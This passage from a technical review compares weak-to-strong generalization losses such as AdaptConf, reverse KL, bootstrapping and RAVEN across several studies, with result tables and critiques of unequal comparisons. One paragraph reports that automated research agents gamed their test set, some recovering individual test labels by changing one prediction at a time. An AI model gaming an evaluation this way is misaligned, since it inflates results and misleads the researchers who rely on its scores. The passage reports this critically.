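Adaptive label smoothing first replaces the weak labels with the student's predictions. Two copies of the student each train on a different half of the examples and predict the other half, so no prediction comes from a model that trained on that example's weak label. The method then measures how much the loss on each example falls during a trial run. It treats a small drop as a sign of noise, so it softens the labels of the 40% of examples with the smallest drops, and sets those with the smallest drops of all to 0.5. But the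 loss also barely drops on examples the student could already answer, so this rule may soften some of the most reliable labels.

The selection method with a PGR of 0.75 keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's representations. It measures this fit in four ways, including how well a logistic regression can predict the label from the representation and how many similar examples have the same label. EleutherAI had used the same two kinds of probe to drop the 10% of examples with the strongest disagreement, and this did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. The models, data and amount of filtering all differ, so the probes alone probably don't explain the agents' better score.

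### Reading the posterior method's score of 0.78

The posterior method scored much higher than the best hand-tuned baseline, but this doesn't show that correcting labels with the student's evidence caused the improvement. The curriculum in the table, which trains on the half of the weak labels with the highest confidence before adding the rest, uses no evidence from the student and still reached 0.68. The researchers' baselines included a closely related method, training on high-confidence weak labels, and none scored above 0.23. Much of the difference between the agents' results and the baselines may therefore come from training details and extensive tuning.

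The posterior recipe combines several prompt wordings, variable error rates, a temperature and repeated training. Wen and colleagues don't report how it scores when each part is removed. Testing a version with a single error rate for all examples would be especially useful, since it would show whether the more complicated model of the weak labels is worthwhile.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Even without these tricks, the best of many attempts on the same test set will score higher than it would on new data. The hand-tuned methods went through far less of this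 selection.

The agents' methods had mixed results on other tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method, after some further tuning of its settings, reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking math solutions and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which are much weaker for code. The posterior method takes its prior from the same kind of prediction, so it should be vulnerable to the same problem.

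Wen and colleagues also tried the posterior method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using data on which chat responses people find more helpful. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic said in its announcement that this trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it used the posterior method, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the agents' best of 0.97.

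Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the prior. They asked the production model to choose between two responses with a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. By the calculation above, if the prior is 0.55 and the weak model is right 70% of the time, the posterior in a disagreement is 0.34, so the weak label still determines the class. Letting the model reason before it answers might produce a more informative prior, but they did not test this.

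## Which variants beat the original loss under equal conditions

Most of the methods described so far beat their baselines in the papers that introduced them. Few studies have trained several of these losses side by side, and the results of those studies are less favorable to the newer losses. AdaptConf has been tested independently three times, with contradictory results, and most other variants have been tested independently at most once. On text, the original loss often does no better than plain fine-tuning.

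### What has to be equal

All students have to learn from the same weak labels, because retraining the weak model with another random seed can change its labels considerably. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, AlexNet's accuracy on wildlife photographs from new camera locations averaged 43.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points between runs. If each loss had its own weak model, variation of that size could hide any effect of the loss.

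For a fair comparison, every method must also have the same access to true labels, including any used to train an auxiliary part of the model, choose its settings or decide when to stop training. Researchers have true labels for measuring accuracy, but nobody would have them in the future situation that the experiment imitates. EleutherAI therefore decided when to stop training by how well the student predicted held-out weak labels.

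The ablation by Lang and colleagues shows how gains from extra labels can be mistaken for gains from a better loss. One version trained the judge on true labels from another task but ignored its scores and used plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. It beat the original loss by 0.48 points on SciQ, 0.03 on BoolQ and 0.93 on CosmosQA. The full method beat the original loss by 1.10, 0.86 and 2.51 points, so the extra task alone accounts for 44%, 3% and 37% of its lead.

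The number of updates and their size matter because students tend to improve first and then start copying the weak model's mistakes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyzed this in a simplified mathematical model. In their bound on the student's error, the error at the start of training has the weight

(1 − δμ/d)^T ≈ exp(−δμT/d),

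where T is the number of updates, δ sets the step size, d is the number of input dimensions and μ measures the curvature of the loss. Halving the step size affects this weight as much as halving the number of updates. In simulations with 2,000 updates, well-pretrained students soon outperformed the weak model and then slowly slid back toward its error. A loss that only shrinks the gradients can therefore look better after a fixed number of updates, because the student has not yet gone as far down that slope. Adam cancels a constant reduction, but not one that grows during training, as happens when a loss gives less weight to examples on which the student has become confident.

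Each loss should also get the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for choosing among them, and the comparison should use several seeds. Varying the seed doesn't capture all the variation, though. The same 2026 study fine-tuned students from hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two language models, and accuracy kept fluctuating from one late checkpoint to the next even after averaging over five seeds.

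Plain fine-tuning should get as much hyperparameter tuning as the new loss, and it should use soft labels if the other methods do. Otherwise, the new loss may score higher only because the baseline is poor.

### Six losses on the same weak labels

Lang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of losses that use a single weak model. They trained Qwen-14B on labels from GPT-2 and from Qwen-1.8B, using the default settings of OpenAI's code. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the average difference from the original loss over the six tests, calculated from their scores.

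| Training method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 64.70 | 64.91 | 67.17 | 83.80 | 78.92 | 79.13 | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.90 | 65.89 | 71.99 | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 | −0.84 |
| Original loss | 82.20 | 62.22 | 73.37 | 89.50 | 82.53 | 81.34 | 0 |
| Product loss | 81.60 | 61.02 | 73.40 | 89.40 | 82.47 | 82.95 | −0.05 |
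| AdaptConf | 74.00 | 62.83 | 67.77 | 89.60 | 81.79 | 80.13 | −2.51 |
| Reverse KL | 78.50 | 66.29 | 74.10 | 88.60 | 82.62 | 82.45 | +0.23 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 80.00 | 65.80 | 71.96 | 88.80 | 83.33 | 81.84 | +0.10 |
| Selection by a trained judge | 83.30 | 68.64 | 75.11 | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 | +2.29 |
| True labels | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 | |

Selection by the judge is the only method that beats the original loss in all six tests, and the only one that had extra true labels. Reverse KL beats the original in four tests, Jensen-Shannon in three, and the product loss and AdaptConf in two each. AdaptConf wins its two tests by 0.61 and 0.10 points, and trails by as much as 8.20 points in the others.

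The small average leads of reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon depend entirely on BoolQ with GPT-2. Without that test, reverse KL trails the original loss by 0.53 points and Jensen-Shannon trails it by 0.60, while the product loss leads it by 0.18. On that test, the original loss, the product loss and AdaptConf, which all use the student's own predictions in the target, left the student less accurate than its weak model. Plain fine-tuning recovered only 4% of the performance gap there, so the student's predictions were probably too poor to be worth reinforcing.

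AdaptConf also did worse than plain fine-tuning, by 3.1 to 4.2 points, on all three datasets with GPT-2, which is wrong on about a third of the test items. One possible explanation is that AdaptConf, as printed, gives the student's prediction half the weight in the target whenever the two models agree, which makes the student more confident in mistakes they share. When the student confidently disagrees, its prediction gets hardly any weight.

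Lang and colleagues report no repeated runs, standard deviations or confidence intervals. Their SciQ scores in the table are all multiples of 0.1 points, which suggests a test set of 1,000 items. At 90% accuracy, a score on that many items has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the SciQ differences with Qwen-1.8B are too small to rank most of these losses. AdaptConf's 8.2-point deficit with GPT-2 is too large to be sampling error, but it could still be the result of one bad training run.

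Using the default settings for every loss may favor the original loss and the product loss over later ones, because OpenAI's code, which sets those defaults, already contained these two. But the original loss was at a disadvantage in one respect, because the default maximum for α is lower than the one Burns and colleagues used for their largest students.

### Tests with tuning and repeated runs

Jeon and colleagues tuned every method, including the baselines, with a grid search over the learning rate, number of epochs and method-specific settings. They chose settings by validation loss but don't specify whether the validation labels were true or weak. They ran the image experiments ten times and the text experiments three times. For AdaptConf, they used Guo and colleagues' original implementation, so their result doesn't depend on whether the printed formula has the wrong sign.

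In most of their tests, the student's data differ from the data on which the weak model learned the task (a distribution shift). In the image tests, AlexNet supervised a linear classifier on top of a frozen vision transformer. The text tests used small Llama and Qwen models as supervisors. The next table covers the methods with a single weak model. Bootstrapping adds an intermediate-size model, which learns from the weak labels and then labels the data for the final student.

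| Data and student | Weak model | Plain fine-tuning | Original loss | AdaptConf | Bootstrapping | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 43.83 | 46.82 | 47.97 | 47.92 | 48.76 | 94.76 |
| Camelyon17, new hospitals | 66.90 | 67.83 | 68.90 | 67.85 | 70.84 | 97.93 |
| FMoW, new years | 26.18 | 25.68 | 24.75 | 25.57 | 25.97 | 59.72 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.90 | 66.83 | 68.26 | 67.88 | 65.72 | 74.49 |
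| Amazon, new reviewers, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.17 | 68.60 | 68.19 | 67.88 | 68.59 | 72.15 |
| Amazon, new reviewers, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.34 | 67.69 | 67.12 | 67.26 | 67.79 | 70.78 |
| Amazon, new reviewers, Qwen2.5-14B | 66.34 | 70.97 | 70.82 | 70.20 | 70.00 | 75.66 |
| MedQA, new exam system, Meditron-7B | 25.70 | 26.00 | 26.30 | 25.70 | 25.80 | 27.60 |
| MedQA, new exam system, Meditron-70B | 25.70 | 27.57 | 27.54 | 27.26 | 27.32 | 36.37 |
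| Amazon, no shift, Llama-3.1-8B | 69.74 | 70.23 | 70.02 | 70.02 | 70.06 | 71.33 |
| Amazon, no shift, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.71 | 68.61 | 68.18 | 68.10 | 68.32 | 69.42 |

AdaptConf beat the original loss in two of the 11 tests, tied in one and lost in eight, scoring 0.22 points lower on average. In the image tests with distribution shift, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On ImageNet, however, the standard deviations are 0.12 points for the original loss and 0.04 for AdaptConf, so the original loss's 0.38-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

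The original loss beat plain fine-tuning in three of four image tests. On text, it did worse than plain fine-tuning in six of seven tests, and AdaptConf did worse in all seven. In the four text tests with published standard deviations, the original loss trailed plain fine-tuning by 0.21 to 0.57 points. Each gap was more than three standard errors, though this is a rough figure with only three runs. The original loss's one win on text was on MedQA with Meditron-7B, where training on true labels gave only 27.6%.

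Tests with eight other model pairs produced the same split. The original loss had a higher average PGR than plain fine-tuning for all four image pairs and a lower one for all four text pairs. AdaptConf beat the original loss for four of the eight pairs.

The large gains that Burns and colleagues reported for language tasks came with much larger gaps between weak model and student, which may explain the apparent conflict with this result. The Amazon reviews may also be a poor fit for the loss. Students trained on true labels reached only 69% to 76%, so many of the reviews are probably ambiguous, and a hardened self-target pushes the student toward certainty even on those.

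Bootstrapping beat the original loss in seven of the 11 tests, including all three with shifted image data. But it requires training an additional model, and it did worse than plain fine-tuning in seven tests. In a related method, EleutherAI used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

### More weak models instead of a different loss

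The remaining methods in the same study use at least three weak models. Jeon and colleagues adapted Liu and Alahi's co-supervised learning, which trains specialists on different groups of cameras, hospitals, years or reviewers. The student first learns from a generalist, then takes each label from the specialist that best agrees with the student's predictions from the previous round. For images, co-supervised learning used five or seven weak models, while the other methods in the table used three.

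| Data and student | Original loss, one weak model | Average of three | Bayesian method | Co-supervised learning | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 47.97 | 49.38 | 49.96 | 49.83 | 52.79 |
| Camelyon17, new hospitals | 68.90 | 72.18 | 68.74 | 70.00 | 73.67 |
| FMoW, new years | 24.75 | 27.54 | 25.89 | 28.70 | 29.46 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 68.26 | 67.11 | 49.98 | 68.60 | 67.90 |
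| Amazon, new reviewers, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.19 | 68.45 | 67.03 | 69.95 | 71.14 |
| Amazon, new reviewers, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.12 | 67.64 | 64.44 | 67.60 | 70.15 |
| Amazon, new reviewers, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.82 | 70.52 | 59.07 | 70.98 | 71.34 |
| MedQA, new exam system, Meditron-7B | 26.30 | 25.70 | 24.70 | 25.30 | 26.50 |
| MedQA, new exam system, Meditron-70B | 27.54 | 26.08 | 20.90 | 25.22 | 27.73 |
| Amazon, no shift, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.02 | 70.33 | 66.29 | 69.97 | 70.44 |
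| Amazon, no shift, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.18 | 68.50 | 63.23 | 68.56 | 68.94 |

RAVEN beat the original loss in 10 of 11 tests, but it used three weak models instead of one. Averaging the three models' labels is a fairer baseline, and RAVEN beat that in all 11 tests, so learning the weights helps when several weak models are available. It is unclear how much of RAVEN's lead would remain if the original loss also used the averaged labels. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, a self-target did add to the benefit of averaged labels.

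The student trained with the Bayesian method did worse here than the weak model in all seven text tests and on ImageNet. The method did better when Cui and colleagues tested it. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own implementation, so the poor results could come from the method, the implementation or the settings.

This study's preference-training experiments include neither the original loss nor AdaptConf, because the weak model's outputs don't match the student's in that setting. The study therefore provides evidence on these two losses only for classification.

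### A close result over 21 datasets

EleutherAI compared losses on more datasets than any of the other groups, with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the weak model and Llama 3 8B as the student. It started with 25 datasets and dropped four on which every model was nearly perfect. The original loss, with α = 0.5 and a threshold at the median of the last 32 predictions, beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21.

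The original loss improved results on 16 datasets and worsened them on five, but the strength of this evidence depends on the statistical test. A one-sided paired t-test, which compares average differences, gave p = 0.135, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = 0.079. A sign test, which EleutherAI did not report, counts only the wins and gives p of about 0.013. The results probably differ because most of the 16 gains are small and some of the five declines are large. The original loss therefore probably helps on a majority of such datasets, but its average benefit is uncertain.

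EleutherAI points out that the original loss also had little effect at comparable model sizes in the 2023 experiments, so larger students might have benefited more.

### AdaptConf with image-and-text models

The third independent test of AdaptConf gave much more favorable results. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, as the student and trained it on DomainNet, which contains photographs, drawings and other kinds of images in 345 classes. The study ran each loss with five seeds and used 20% of the weakly labeled data for tuning.

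CLIP was fine-tuned either with a linear probe, which trains only a classifier on the image features, or with prompt tuning, which learns the text prompt that accompanies each class name. The table gives accuracy in percent. Soft-label distillation is the equivalent of plain fine-tuning here.

| Images | Weak model | Probe: soft labels | Probe: original loss | Probe: AdaptConf | Prompt: soft labels | Prompt: original loss | Prompt: AdaptConf |
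|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.15 | 70.69 | 67.41 | 70.68 | 69.57 | 69.20 | 69.97 |
| Infographics | 31.71 | 35.78 | 18.37 | 33.78 | 36.03 | 20.97 | 35.96 |
| Paintings | 67.90 | 68.28 | 66.92 | 67.86 | 68.37 | 68.61 | 68.18 |
| Quick drawings | 46.70 | 48.15 | 30.59 | 47.80 | 47.34 | 43.60 | 47.42 |
| Photographs | 85.10 | 83.66 | 84.00 | 83.84 | 83.70 | 83.92 | 83.59 |
| Sketches | 52.26 | 59.88 | 56.79 | 60.18 | 59.93 | 58.49 | 59.95 |
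| Average | 58.47 | 61.07 | 54.01 | 60.69 | 60.82 | 57.47 | 60.85 |

AdaptConf leads the original loss by an average of 6.7 points with the linear probe and 3.4 with prompt tuning. But 81% of the first lead and 93% of the second come from infographics and quick drawings, where accuracy with the original loss collapsed. The weak model labels both kinds of image poorly, and with a large fixed α, the student learns mostly from its own guesses among 345 classes. A smaller α might have prevented the collapse.

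AdaptConf did not beat soft-label distillation, though. Their scores are within half a point of each other in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and distillation is 2 points ahead in the remaining one. This fits the printed formula, which often comes close to plain fine-tuning when there are many classes. That similarity protects AdaptConf where the original loss fails, but it also limits what the self-target can add.

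Whether AdaptConf improves on plain training also depends on the baseline. In Li and colleagues' linear-probe results, it averages 3.0 points above ordinary cross-entropy on hard labels, which scored 57.66%, but 0.4 points below soft labels.

Li and colleagues ran further tests with other weak models, other students and OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects. AdaptConf beat the original loss in 38 of the paper's 46 comparisons. On OfficeHome, it won all eight comparisons and outscored soft-label distillation by more than 2 points on average. With five different weak models on clipart, it won all five comparisons with the linear probe but lost all five with prompt tuning.

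The results warrant some caution because the tables have no standard deviations and most of the printed OfficeHome averages don't match the scores they summarize. The setup description also implies that the final test includes images the student trained on, although this may be a notation error.

Li and colleagues' method outperformed every confidence loss on DomainNet, with an average of 64.74%. It uses an ordinary KL loss on soft labels and learns one representative vector for each class, starting from CLIP's encoding of the class name. On this benchmark, which part of the student was trained and how it was initialized therefore mattered more than the choice between AdaptConf and soft-label distillation.

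### The evidence for each variant

Several variants have been compared with the original loss only in the papers that proposed them. Among those that use no extra information, Confidence-Adaptive Cross Entropy has the best record. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the original loss also performed better with reverse cross-entropy, although adding the self-target to ordinary cross-entropy had helped only slightly.

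The table omits the trust functions and the posterior method because their published results include no matched comparison with the original loss. Where several groups tested a variant, the table lists their results in the same order as the groups.

| Variant | Tested by | Information used | Ahead of the original loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Lang and colleagues; Jeon and colleagues; EleutherAI | One weak model | 2 of 6; 7 of 11; at most 5 of 21 | Good evidence that the order depends on the task |
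| AdaptConf | Guo and colleagues; Lang and colleagues; Jeon and colleagues; Li and colleagues | One weak model | 7 of 7; 2 of 6; 2 of 11; 38 of 46 | Contradictory; best on images with many classes |
| Product loss | Lang and colleagues | One weak model | 2 of 6, average −0.05 points | Weak; no repeated runs reported |
| Reverse KL | Lang and colleagues | One weak model | 4 of 6, average +0.23 points | Weak; lead depends on one test |
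| Jensen-Shannon | Lang and colleagues | One weak model | 3 of 6, average +0.10 points | Weak; lead depends on one test |
| Entropy penalty, confidence window | EleutherAI | One weak model | No convincing gain even over cross-entropy | Moderate; many datasets, one model pair |
| Original loss with reverse cross-entropy | Yao and colleagues | One weak model | Consistently, on one dataset | Weak; only α = 0.2 |
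| Confidence-Adaptive Cross Entropy | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* | One weak model | 16 of 17, median +0.35 points | Moderate; several seeds, no independent test |
| Bootstrapping | Jeon and colleagues | One weak model and an intermediate model | 7 of 11 | Moderate; mixed results |
| Average of weak models | Jeon and colleagues | Three weak models | 7 of 11 | Moderate; clearest on shifted images |
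| Bayesian method | Jeon and colleagues | Three weak models | 2 of 11 | Weak; possible implementation problem |
| Co-supervised learning | Jeon and colleagues | Three to seven specialized weak models | 8 of 11 | Moderate; unequal information |
| RAVEN | Jeon and colleagues | Three weak models | 10 of 11 | Moderate; unequal information, no independent test |
| Selection by a trained judge | Lang and colleagues | One weak model and true labels from another task | 6 of 6, average +2.29 points | Weak as evidence for the loss; extra labels explain part of the lead |
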